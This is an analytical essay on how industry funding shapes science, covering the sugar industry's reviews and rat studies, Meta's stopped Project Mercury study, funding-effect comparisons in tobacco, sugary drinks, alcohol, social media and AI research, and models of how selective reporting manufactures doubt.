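*Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), by the historians Johns and Oppenheimer, argues that Kearns and her colleagues misread the order of events. Hegsted's group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The sugar industry offered money for a review only after hearing of these findings, which were bad for butter. According to CUNY SPH's summary of the historians' case, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the American Heart Association already favoured a low-fat diet, while the theory that sugar caused heart disease had much less support. Food companies also paid scientists on both sides. The historians did not defend the sugar industry, but they found no "smoking gun" and no conspiracy.

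In their letter *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz answered that what the Harvard scientists already believed was irrelevant, and that scientists should apply the same criteria to all the evidence, whatever they believe and whoever pays them. They also denied claiming that the review changed the course of dietary science. Johns and Oppenheimer, replying in the same issue, quoted the group's remarks to journalists, including one that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They added that reviews of this type in the 1960s normally mixed evidence with opinion, and that nobody had shown that the sugar money had changed this one.

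The historians have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. The abstract of the 2016 paper suggests that an industry research programme "successfully cast doubt" on sugar's dangers, which is a stronger claim than the 2018 letter makes. Correspondence between a sponsor and its authors can't show that the programme succeeded. That would require tracing how later scientists and officials used the review, then separating its influence from that of the many other papers blaming fat.

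The funding could have skewed the literature even if their account of the timing is right. If Hegsted already held the view, the foundation had no need to corrupt him. It could find a respected scientist who sincerely agreed with it, pay him to write more and leave the scientists who disagreed to find money elsewhere. The literature would then favour sugar without anyone changing his mind. Comparing many funded and unfunded studies is a far better test for this bias than examining one review.

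The papers show that the foundation wanted an answer to sugar's critics, chose the authors and followed the drafts, and that readers weren't told of its involvement. They don't show that Hegsted wrote anything he did not believe. They also don't rule out that industry funding can be acceptable in general. John Sievenpiper, a nutrition researcher at the University of Toronto, argues in Science News' *Sugar industry sought to sugarcoat causes of heart disease* that food differs from tobacco because sugar and fat are neither always bad nor always good. He would let scientists accept industry money if they published their study plans in advance, so that reviewers could check whether anyone had changed the question midway, which Hegsted's readers could not do.

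### The rats and the tooth-decay programme

The foundation funded an experiment called Project 259 but stopped paying for it before it was finished. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs its history. The foundation wanted to know why sugar and starch had different effects on fats in the blood, and whether gut bacteria explained it. Hickson seems to have been curious about this, since in 1965 he had written to Hegsted about a related difference between sugar and starch that had "disturbed me for some time".

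Between June 1968 and September 1970 the foundation gave W.F.R. Pover, a biochemist at the University of Birmingham in England, $29,304 to compare ordinary rats with rats raised in sealed isolators so that they had no gut bacteria. In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet. He next planned to expose the same rats to bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides then rose, that would show bacteria were responsible. An awkward side result of a preliminary experiment was that the urine of sugar-fed rats contained less of a substance that inhibits beta-glucuronidase, an enzyme that other scientists had linked to bladder cancer.

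Pover needed about 12 more weeks of funding. In September 1970 Hickson told industry executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation did not extend the grant. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results. They accept that Pover may have failed to find another sponsor, or may have finished and been unable to publish, but point out that either would have happened after the foundation's decision.

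They also suggest a motive. Under a 1958 law, a food that caused cancer in animals could lose its official status as safe. In October 1969 the Food and Drug Administration removed that status from cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours. A sugar executive who read about beta-glucuronidase that autumn had reason to worry, even though Pover's rats had no reported tumours and a change in one enzyme does not establish that a food causes cancer.

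The foundation may have ended the grant because it lost patience. It had first approved 15 months and had already extended them to 27, partly because Pover's equipment arrived late. But it is odd to fund 27 months of work and then refuse the last 12 weeks, and an internal report of 1974 treated the results as meaningful, interpreting them as suggesting that gut bacteria had helped to turn sugar into triglycerides. The evidence that the foundation kept useful results to itself is therefore stronger than the evidence of why it ended the grant.

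The documents on tooth decay show a different tactic, because the sugar industry could not plausibly deny that sugar rots teeth. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) describes how the industry tried to direct attention to ways of preventing decay other than eating less sugar. The industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes to break up dental plaque. It also built relations with the federal dental institute that was planning a national research programme, and sent the institute a report on what to study. The institute's first call for research proposals incorporated 78% of that report.

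That percentage is striking because it compares the industry's text with what the government did, which the papers on Project 226 never do. It still doesn't show how much the institute followed the industry and how much it already had the same ideas. A vaccine against tooth decay would have been useful, and many dentists would have recommended looking for one. As with tobacco, the industry could benefit from worthwhile research if it replaced research on eating less sugar.

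### Meta's stopped study

School districts, states and families are suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and other social media companies over harm to young users. Their lawyers have obtained internal documents, as happened in the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s. A November 2025 filing for the school districts described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen arranged for people to stop using Facebook and Instagram. According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), those who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

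The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work and decided internally that bad press about the company had tainted the results. Staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then the head of global public policy, that the findings were valid. One employee worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves. According to the filing, Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

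Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* reports that he also said the work was only a pilot for a larger study, and that it showed only that users who already thought Facebook harmed them "felt better when they stopped using it". He accused the plaintiffs of picking quotations to mislead.

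Stone's objection is serious. People know when they have stopped using Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Seven days is also short, and a study of Facebook users in general can't show much about teenage girls on Instagram. But the objection doesn't explain why a company with billions of users would not run a better study if it thought the question important and the pilot too weak. A plan for a larger study, or a memo written at the time about the flaws, would support Meta's account, while a memo mainly about headlines would support the plaintiffs'. Most of the documents remained sealed in July 2026, and Meta was still contesting how much the public should see.

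Jacobs, in *Meta shut down an internal study*, reports other allegations in the filing, including that Meta often blocked tests of stricter safety features because it feared slower growth. Other messages suggest that several companies sponsored child advocacy groups while those groups publicly endorsed the companies' safety practices. Sponsorship alone does not make a group a front group, but parents reading the endorsement would want to know about the funding.

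Further internal documents released in October 2026 made the dispute more like the tobacco case. Jonathan Haidt is a psychologist who has linked social media to a decline in young people's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him while it rebuffed its own staff's proposals to study teenagers' health. The Guardian reported that employees discussed a "whisper strategy" against him, according to Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026).

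A company is entitled to criticize a scientist who is wrong, and researchers disagree about how much of the decline social media explains. But a whispering campaign hides who is speaking, so listeners can't allow for the company's interest. These reports establish that the strategy was discussed, not that it was carried out. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, O'Connor (2026), a philosopher who studies how misleading evidence spreads, treats the papers as the clearest sign yet that Meta has worked to control the science on its products. She also concedes that it is "tricky to prove" that social media is causing the harm. By 1969, the evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was already overwhelming, so Meta, unlike the tobacco companies then, could turn out to be partly right about its product even if it behaved as they did.

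In July 2026 IBTimes UK noted that no trial had yet tested the claims about the buried research. Juries and judges have since heard from some of the people behind such documents. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety* that Arturo Béjar, a former safety engineer at Meta, testified in August that the company had ignored his concerns about children. Four states were due to open a trial in Oakland that month, and Meta said they wanted as much as $1.4 trillion in penalties. Testimony under cross-examination is better evidence than a quotation in a filing, but it is still much weaker than the detailed findings that Kessler made about tobacco.

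### What archives leave out

All of these collections exist because someone had a reason and a chance to open the files. No lawsuit has exposed the files of alcohol or gambling companies on the scale of tobacco's, so we know less about what their executives privately thought. They may have behaved better, or it may only be that nobody has seen their letters. Researchers make the imbalance worse by returning to the industries they can read about. *The science of spin*, a study of tactics for manufacturing doubt, chose five cases because each was "already well-documented" and avoided companies that were in litigation at the time. Choosing cases this way is sensible for collecting examples of tactics, but it can't show how common the tactics are.

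The collections also differ greatly in size. UCSF's researchers based their account of Project 226 on about 340 documents, all of them correspondence between the sugar industry and two scientists, Hegsted and the chemist Roger Adams. Such correspondence records what the industry told its advisers, but it is much less likely to include what executives said among themselves or proposals the foundation considered and dropped.

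The tobacco archive holds 14 million documents, so a historian can find a quotation for almost any claim, and nobody knows how many memos urged the companies to admit what they knew. Researchers could guard against this by fixing the search terms and drawing a random sample of the results before reading any of them. They could also give the documents to people with different expectations. Glantz received the stolen tobacco files in the 1990s and later co-wrote the sugar studies, so he came to the sugar industry's documents with a pattern already in mind. Johns and Oppenheimer also looked at what the dairy industry had funded, and they reached a different conclusion.

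Disclosure can also discourage research. In August 2026 a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research private because he had learned from an earlier leak that others would misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He may have been right about the leak, but the same reasoning could lead a company to do less research on its products, or to send the findings through its lawyers.

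*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics at the state's request, proposes ways to get such information from AI companies without waiting for a lawsuit. It recommends that developers publish information about their systems and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also recommends that outside evaluators test the systems, which matters because a company can't disclose the results of a study it decided not to run.

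## How industry-funded research compares with independent research

To find out whether industry money skews a field's conclusions, researchers collect the published studies or reviews on a single question, such as whether secondhand smoke causes disease. Readers who don't know who paid for each paper sort the papers by conclusion. Someone else looks up the authors' ties to industry. If the papers with ties reach the industry's preferred answer much more often than the rest, the researchers have found a funding effect.

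The people judging a paper's conclusions must not know who funded it, because many conclusions are vague. Someone who knew that a soft drink company had paid for a review might read "more research is needed" as an evasion, but read the same words from a university team as ordinary caution. Even with this precaution, a comparison of published papers would miss an experiment like Pover's on germ-free rats, whose results never seem to have been published.

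### Passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), which examined 106 reviews. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

Barnes and Bero express the difference as an odds ratio of 88.4. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among the industry-affiliated reviews, 29 found no harm and two found harm, so the odds of finding no harm were 14.5. Among the others, 10 found no harm and 65 found harm, so the odds were about 0.15. Dividing the first odds by the second gives roughly 94, and adjusting for the reviews' quality, date and other factors brings this to 88.4. Bero, in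 *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, later described the result as "about 90 times more likely", but that confuses odds with probability. An industry-affiliated review was about seven times as likely as another review to find no harm.

Nothing else Barnes and Bero measured predicted a review's conclusion, including its quality and whether it had been peer reviewed. A legislator therefore could not have relied on sloppy methods to identify the industry's reviews. But the estimate for quality was very imprecise, so the study could have missed a sizeable link between quality and conclusion.

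The tobacco industry argued that the independent reviews were the biased ones, because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Bero replies that about a fifth of the published, peer-reviewed studies of passive smoking had no statistically significant result. Interviews with researchers showed that such studies are published about two years later than the others. This delay partly supports the industry's argument, since a review written in the meantime would miss them. But all the reviewers could read the same journals, so the delay doesn't explain why their conclusions differed so sharply depending on their ties to the industry.

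### Sugary drinks and alcohol

There are far fewer reviews to compare for sugary drinks. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) found 17 systematic reviews of whether the drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, giving 18 conclusions. Two researchers sorted these without knowing who had funded the reviews, and agreed 93% of the time. Five of the six conclusions by authors with ties to food or drinks companies were that the evidence was insufficient or contradictory, compared with two of the other 12.

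Reviews with ties were five times as likely as those without to find no clear link, but with so few reviews the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 19. Two of the six reviews with ties had the same lead author, so they are not entirely separate evidence. The one that didn't fit this pattern had a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, may have little stake in soda.

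When industry-tied and independent reviews disagree about sugary drinks, only evidence about the drinks themselves can show which group was biased. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that independent scientists can have prejudices too, but they think the industry-tied reviews were mistaken, because a newer meta-analysis and the two largest and best trials in children found that the drinks do add weight.

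Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues relied on the ties that authors declared, but a similar comparison of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks also counted undisclosed ties. According to *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020), 18 of 22 reviews by authors with food industry ties were favourable to the drinks, compared with one of nine by authors without such ties. The original paper misprinted the second figure as four of nine.

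Alcohol is a harder case because scientists still disagree about whether light drinking protects the heart. Golder and McCambridge (2021), in *Alcohol, cardiovascular disease and industry funding*, examined 60 systematic reviews. Fourteen had at least one author who had at some time received research money from the alcohol industry. All 14 found a protective effect, as did 25 of the other 46.

If each review had a 54% chance of finding protection regardless of who paid for it, all 14 reviews with industry ties would find protection about once in 5,000 tries. But 11 of the 14 came from two groups of co-authors, and reviews by the same group tend to agree. Counting each group's reviews as one leaves five, and all five would find protection about once in 20 tries. The reviews also asked different questions. Nearly all of those with industry ties looked at broad outcomes such as coronary heart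 disease, while most of the others looked at particular conditions such as high blood pressure or stroke, for which the true answer may be different.

An earlier study of the research underlying such reviews mostly found no funding effect. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) compared 84 studies that had followed drinkers and non-drinkers over time, looking at six outcomes. Possible industry funding made no detectable difference to the results for deaths from heart disease, new cases of heart disease, deaths from cardiovascular disease in general or deaths from all causes. It did make a detectable difference for new strokes. The eight studies with possible industry funding found that drinkers had a 12% lower risk, while the ten without it found a 7% higher risk, which is small enough to be consistent with no effect.

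The lack of a difference elsewhere is weaker evidence than it seems. McCambridge and Hartwell counted a study as possibly funded if an author had ever accepted travel money, or if the author's university had ever taken alcohol money for health research. This loose definition puts many independent scientists in the industry group, which would make a real effect harder to detect. Still, a cohort study may leave less room for bias than a review, whose authors decide which studies to trust.

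### Altering, choosing and steering

Industry funding may be associated with favourable conclusions because the funder alters the results, picks researchers who already agree with it, or steers which questions scientists ask. The comparisons above can't show whether funders altered results or picked sympathetic researchers, because either would produce the same imbalance. They also can't show whether funders influenced which questions were studied, because every paper in them addresses the same question.

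Researchers need an earlier version of a work to detect whether it was altered. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) compares two drafts of a review with the published article. Philip Morris had commissioned the review in 1997 from a consultant, Frank Sullivan. Sullivan's first draft concluded that smoking during pregnancy and secondhand smoke after birth were each independent risk factors for sudden infant death. After he received comments from company executives and met them, he wrote that the effects of secondhand smoke after birth were "less well established". The article acknowledged the company's funding but not its executives' comments. One of the sources Sullivan added to support the new conclusion was an earlier review that the industry had also funded, though an author can change his mind for good reasons.

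The full data from an industry-funded study can support a different conclusion from the one published. Tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study meant to show that earlier research had wrongly counted some smokers as non-smokers, and an industry consultant published it under his name alone. One of the Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later reported that the consultant had left out results that did not fit that claim. Bero writes that including them changed the study's conclusion.

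A company can also tilt a study by choosing the method that suits it, without changing anything afterwards. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's standard of proof. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. Studies of the 2020 election, which Meta ran with outside academics, were stricter. One found that people who left the platform voted less for Donald Trump, by 2.6%. That result had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the figure to 7.6%, and the team called it not significant. The correction was good practice, but the same finding would have counted under the looser standard used for benefits.

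Researchers would have to follow scientists over time to detect whether companies fund those who already agree with them. If a scientist's papers favoured the industry before its first grant, the money did not change the scientist's mind. The historians who disputed the account of Project 226 made this argument about one scientist, Hegsted, but none of the comparisons here tests it across a whole field. Assigning grants by lottery among qualified applicants would be a better test, though a company that wants a particular answer has little reason to agree to it. Company documents show that some funders did look for allies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes tobacco lawyers seeking out academics already doing work that suited the industry, such as research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

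Researchers can detect industry steering by comparing the topics of studies instead of their conclusions. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which the 1998 tobacco settlement dissolved, offers an unusually good test because it awarded grants in two ways. Outside scientists reviewed one set of proposals, worth about $11 million between 1989 and 1993, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed another set, worth about $4 million. Almost two-thirds of these projects studied tobacco smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed in, not how it affected their health. Bero thinks the industry may have wanted figures to support its claim that non-smokers breathed in too little smoke to matter.

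The preference for safer subjects also appears in a much larger collection of papers. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) found that publications with tobacco industry involvement concentrated on chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agriculture, and dealt with health much less often. Cigarette makers need chemists and crop scientists for ordinary business, so this doesn't prove that they meant to distract anyone, but it could have the same effect on what the public learns about smoking as a deliberate distraction.

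### Social media research

The four researchers who wrote about Meta's standards of proof have since measured the technology industry's ties to science. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several of their sister journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched a public database of scientific papers and company announcements of grants and fellowships. They counted a tie if an author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them or published with its employees. The tie also had to fall within the journal's disclosure period, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. The team checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources.

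Nearly half the papers (49%) had at least one author with such a tie. Only 20% had a tie that a reader could have discovered from the published article, including its funding notes and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

Some of the papers' editors and reviewers had industry ties too. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had ties. They handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of their ties appeared in print. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who allowed the journals to name them had recent ties. If anonymous reviewers resemble those 82, only about one paper in five had no industry tie among its authors, editors or reviewers. That assumption is shaky, because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

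The 49% includes papers that industry did not pay for. The most common tie was having published with company employees, which counted even if the new paper had nothing to do with the company's platform. A scientist who once wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft is in a very different position from one whose laboratory depends on Meta's grants. But the search also missed a lot of industry funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

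Only 21% of authors had any tie to a company, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of funding and collaboration. Those who published most often in these journals almost always had such a tie. Company support may advance scientists' careers, or companies may seek out scientists who are already prominent.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five groups by subject. Industry ties were about as common as expected in work on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were more common than expected in research on why users share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and less common than expected in research on how platforms shape what spreads. A company would presumably prefer the research on why users share misinformation, since it puts the responsibility on users. There were nearly twice as many papers on that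 subject as on platforms, although each attracted about half as many citations.

This is evidence of a shift in topics, but not of its cause. The companies may have drawn scientists away from studying platforms, or they may have supported scientists who were already interested in users. Comparing what the same scientists studied before and after their first industry tie would help to distinguish these explanations. The study also didn't test whether papers with and without industry ties reached different conclusions on the same subject, so it doesn't establish the kind of funding effect that Barnes and Bero found.

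Some caution about the authors is also fair. Three months earlier, they had argued that industry manipulation of technology research was "already well underway", so they expected to find some. They disclose their own past dealings with technology companies, including a Meta grant on which one of them was senior personnel. They have not released their data, because it would identify individual scientists, so others would have to repeat the work from scratch to check it.

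### AI researchers

Abdalla and Abdalla's paper, which brought the tobacco comparison to AI research, is now mostly of historical interest. They examined computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, using publications up to April 2020. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had written on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 had. The count rises to 32 of 33 if it includes anyone who had ever worked for such a company, even as an intern, or had a company fund their graduate studies.

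These percentages exclude professors whose funding was unknown (118 in the whole group, and 16 of the 49 who wrote on ethics). They cover four rich universities and count grants no matter how old. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether the funded professors wrote differently from the rest, and they say they can't prove that technology companies meant to influence academics.

More recent work examines published papers rather than professors' careers. Bosten and Kleinberg studied conflicts of interest in language-processing research from 2000 to 2024, and Giziński and colleagues traced how ideas from large technology companies spread through AI research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite both as evidence that industry influence in computer science is extensive. Their own study of social media is more careful than the count of professors because it counts only ties from the period in which journals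 required disclosure. AI research still needs a comparison like the one Barnes and Bero made for passive smoking, on a question such as whether a particular kind of system is safe.

### The case for taking the money

Scientists often have good reasons to work with an industry. Only Meta can run an experiment across all of Facebook, and Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work on technology is nearly impossible unless companies open their systems. A researcher who refuses all contact may stay independent but learn very little. Industry also pays for a large part of food and nutrition research, and Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues agree that science would be worse off without this funding. Industry-funded research can also be sound. Bero reports no consistent link between sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods, and the alcohol studies with possible industry funding tended to be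 larger than the others.

Industry funding has also gone wrong in alcohol research. Observational studies can't easily settle whether light drinking protects the heart, because many non-drinkers gave up alcohol when they became ill. A trial that assigned people to drink or abstain could give a better answer, but it would be expensive. Researchers approached major alcohol companies, which agreed to pay for the first such trial. According to Golder and McCambridge, it stopped soon after it began, when it emerged that the design was biased and did not adequately study the harms of drinking.

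Disclosure would help readers judge such work. Even Google has argued that the source of funding matters, when it questioned critical research by a campaign group because a rival, Oracle, had funded the group. But disclosure doesn't give anyone money or data for the studies a company would rather not see. Abdalla and Abdalla think legislation could force technology companies to let unaffiliated academics analyse their systems. Scientists would then no longer have to stay on good terms with a company to get the data they needed.

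## Models and experiments on how doubt works

Comparing industry-funded papers with independent ones can show that a literature favours an industry, but not whether this changes what legislators or voters believe. The history of tobacco doesn't settle this either, because there were other reasons smoking laws came slowly. Smoking was a normal habit, even among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians. Researchers can study the effect of a campaign by running a computer model with and without one, or by showing industry messages to people chosen at random.

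### A propagandist who never lies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models scientists, policymakers and one propagandist. The scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new, and the scientists know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. In this example, B works 60% of the time. Believing that B is better stands for accepting any conclusion an industry would rather people didn't reach, such as that smokers should quit.

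Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who think B is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients, while the others use A and learn nothing new from it. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rounds continue until every scientist has given up on B or every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better.

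The policymakers run no experiments. They start out doubtful about B and change their minds by listening to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only the studies in which B worked less than half the time. These studies are real, and the propagandist has no influence over the scientists who ran them.

Weatherall and colleagues ran each version of the model 1,000 times, with between four and 50 scientists. Without the propagandist, the policymakers usually ended up close to the truth. When the propagandist was added, they became almost certain under many settings that A was better, while the scientists became convinced of the opposite. These results exclude the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer, which were at most a tenth of the total.

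### How chance supplies the misleading studies

If B works 60% of the time, a scientist who tries it on ten patients should expect six successes, but some scientists will by chance see successes in fewer than half of their patients. The probability of this in a study of n patients is the sum of C(n, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(n−i) over every i below n/2, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i patients out of n. It is 16.6% for ten patients but only 1.7% for 100.

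Whether these studies can outweigh the rest depends on how many scientists a policymaker listens to. B's success rate must be either 60% or 40%, so by Bayes' rule each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Only the surplus of successes over failures therefore matters. Ten-patient studies have an average surplus of two, while the misleading ones have an average deficit of about 2.8.

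Suppose 20 scientists each test B on ten patients per round. The propagandist finds about 3.3 misleading studies per round, with a combined deficit of 9.4. Listening directly to a scientist adds a surplus of two, so the policymaker has to listen to at least five of the 20 for the evidence to favor the truth on average. If B works only 55% of the time, and the alternative is 45%, more than a quarter of the studies are misleading and the policymaker has to listen to 16 scientists.

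The propagandist has an advantage partly because a policymaker may hear about the same study from both its author and the propagandist, and count it twice. If policymakers spot the duplicates, nine scientists are enough instead of 16. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the overall pattern remained.

Having more scientists doesn't necessarily help. With 40 scientists instead of 20, the propagandist has twice as many misleading studies to pass on, and a policymaker who has time for only five experts is now misled even when B works 60% of the time. A long scientific debate can also hurt, because every extra round moves policymakers further from the truth if the propagandist has more influence on them than the scientists do. Earlier work with this kind of model found that scientists themselves often do better when they take longer to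 agree, because they don't all settle on a wrong answer early.

### Many small studies or a few large ones

The propagandist can also pay for research and publish only what suits the industry. A propagandist with enough money for 1,000 trials of B does best to divide them into studies as small as journals and readers will tolerate. The table shows the expected results if B works 60% of the time.

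| Patients per study | Studies | Misleading studies | Total surplus of failures to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | About 17 | About 47 |
| 100 | 10 | About 0.2 | Less than 1 |

With 100 patients per study, the propagandist has only about a one in six chance of getting even one study worth publishing. With one patient per study, they could publish 400 failures and no successes, although no journal would print them. But all three plans produce the same data, so anyone who saw all 1,000 results would find about 600 successes.

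Small studies do a lot of harm when someone chooses which ones readers see, but little when readers can combine their results. Weatherall and colleagues recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones, and giving scientists more credit for a large study that finds nothing than for several small ones with striking results. Scientists could also pool their small studies before publishing.

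This is good advice, but it has two limits. When the difference between treatments is tiny, a larger study can be more likely to mislead. If B works 50.1% of the time, small studies often end in an exact tie, which the propagandist can't use. Larger studies rarely tie, so they are more likely to favor the worse treatment by chance. The model also assumes that every study uses an equally sound method. In practice, one large trial with a biased design could mislead everybody, and the alcohol industry agreed to pay for a trial with that problem.

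### Balanced reporting

From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who follows this rule and is the policymakers' only source. In each round the journalist reports one study that favours B and one that favours A.

In the 60% example, two studies picked at random would have a combined surplus of four successes on average. One study from each side would have a combined surplus of only about one, because the favourable study is on average a little stronger than the unfavourable one. With balanced reporting, the policymakers still reach the truth, but they take several times as long, so journalists can give an industry some of the delay it wants without meaning to help it. Across the settings Weatherall and colleagues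 tried, balanced reporting never did better on average than reporting two random studies, and often did much worse.

### How well the model fits real policymakers

Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers in their model as updating rationally, but that is true only if the policymakers have no reason to suspect that someone selected the studies. A legislator who receives 17 discouraging studies from a company ought to ask how many studies there were in total. Weatherall and colleagues agree that policymakers could allow for such selection, but warn that some seemingly sensible rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave people permanently divided.

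Industries do use this strategy. *The science of spin* lists misrepresenting data, which includes picking out favourable results, in all five of its cases. In 1954 the cigarette companies' research committee sent a pamphlet promoting research favourable to the industry to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues think the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to believe such tactics delayed tobacco regulation.

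Yet their model fits lung cancer poorly. The propagandist does badly when the true effect is large, and smoking raises the risk of lung cancer so much that few decent studies would miss it by chance. The model is a better guide to sugary drinks or light alcohol use, where the effects are smaller and honest studies get different results. The cigarette companies could not rely on chance misses alone, so they also used sound research on other causes of cancer. Their committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer.

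### Industrial selection

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner worked out how such funding can change a whole field in *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017). Scientists who study the same question often use different methods. A company can find the method that tends to give results it likes and fund the scientists who already use it. With more money, those scientists publish more and train more students, who then use the same method. The field shifts towards the company's view even though no scientist has changed a conclusion to please it.

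One example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Companies funded scientists who tested whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, on the assumption that this would prevent heart failure. These scientists found that the drugs regulated heartbeats very well. Other scientists, whom the companies did not fund, counted deaths and later showed that the drugs were killing patients.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could build up. Suppose half the laboratories in a field measure heart rhythm, half count deaths, and all publish equally often. A company then pays the rhythm laboratories enough to double their output, so they write two-thirds of the papers. If universities hire in proportion to publications, two-thirds of the next generation's laboratories will measure rhythm. With the same support, those laboratories will write four-fifths of the papers, and rhythm laboratories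 in the generation after that will write eight-ninths.

A comparison of funded and independent papers would find a funding effect in this field, even though none of the scientists are dishonest. Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. For example, a public funder who rewards the best publication records could give most of the money to laboratories that the company has already enlarged. To prevent this, the funder would have to reserve money for studies that count deaths, and somebody would first have to notice that the method mattered.

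### When doubt stops paying

Economists have modelled how much doubt a company should buy, since doubt costs money and at some point the company should stop paying for it. In *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), an industry can pay for reports showing that its activity is harmless, and the government chooses whatever policy citizens think is best for them. The citizens give the industry's reports too much credit. In a 2015 draft of the paper, they mistakenly treat the industry's information as equal to other evidence.

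An example with invented numbers shows what these assumptions can lead to. Suppose a tax costs a company $1 million for every percentage point of public confidence that its product is harmful. Each industry report costs $15 million and halves the public's odds that the product is harmful. If the public is 50% sure, the odds are one to one. One report lowers them to one to two, or 33% confidence. This saves the company about $17 million, so the report is just worth buying.

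At 80% confidence, the odds are four to one. A single report would now lose money, because it would cost $15 million and lower confidence only to 67%, saving $13 million. But three reports would lower it to 33%, saving $47 million at a cost of $45 million. At 89%, or eight to one, any number of reports would lose money. Four would lose the least, saving $56 million at a cost of $60 million, so the company gives up.

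The company in this example spends the most shortly before it stops. A burst of reassuring reports might therefore mean that the public is nearly convinced of the harm. The company would also hold out longer if it had more to lose. If the tax were ten times as high, a single report at 89% would save $89 million, and the company would keep going. This may partly explain why cigarette companies, with so much at stake, carried on long after the science was clear.

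A government that follows public opinion may not want to correct it. In Bramoullé and Orset's model in *Manufacturing doubt*, the government may even support research that allows companies to reassure citizens falsely, since reassured citizens feel better off. They find that an independent research agency limits the damage. This doesn't necessarily contradict Holman and Bruner, because an agency that decides what needs studying differs from a funder that rewards whoever has published the most.

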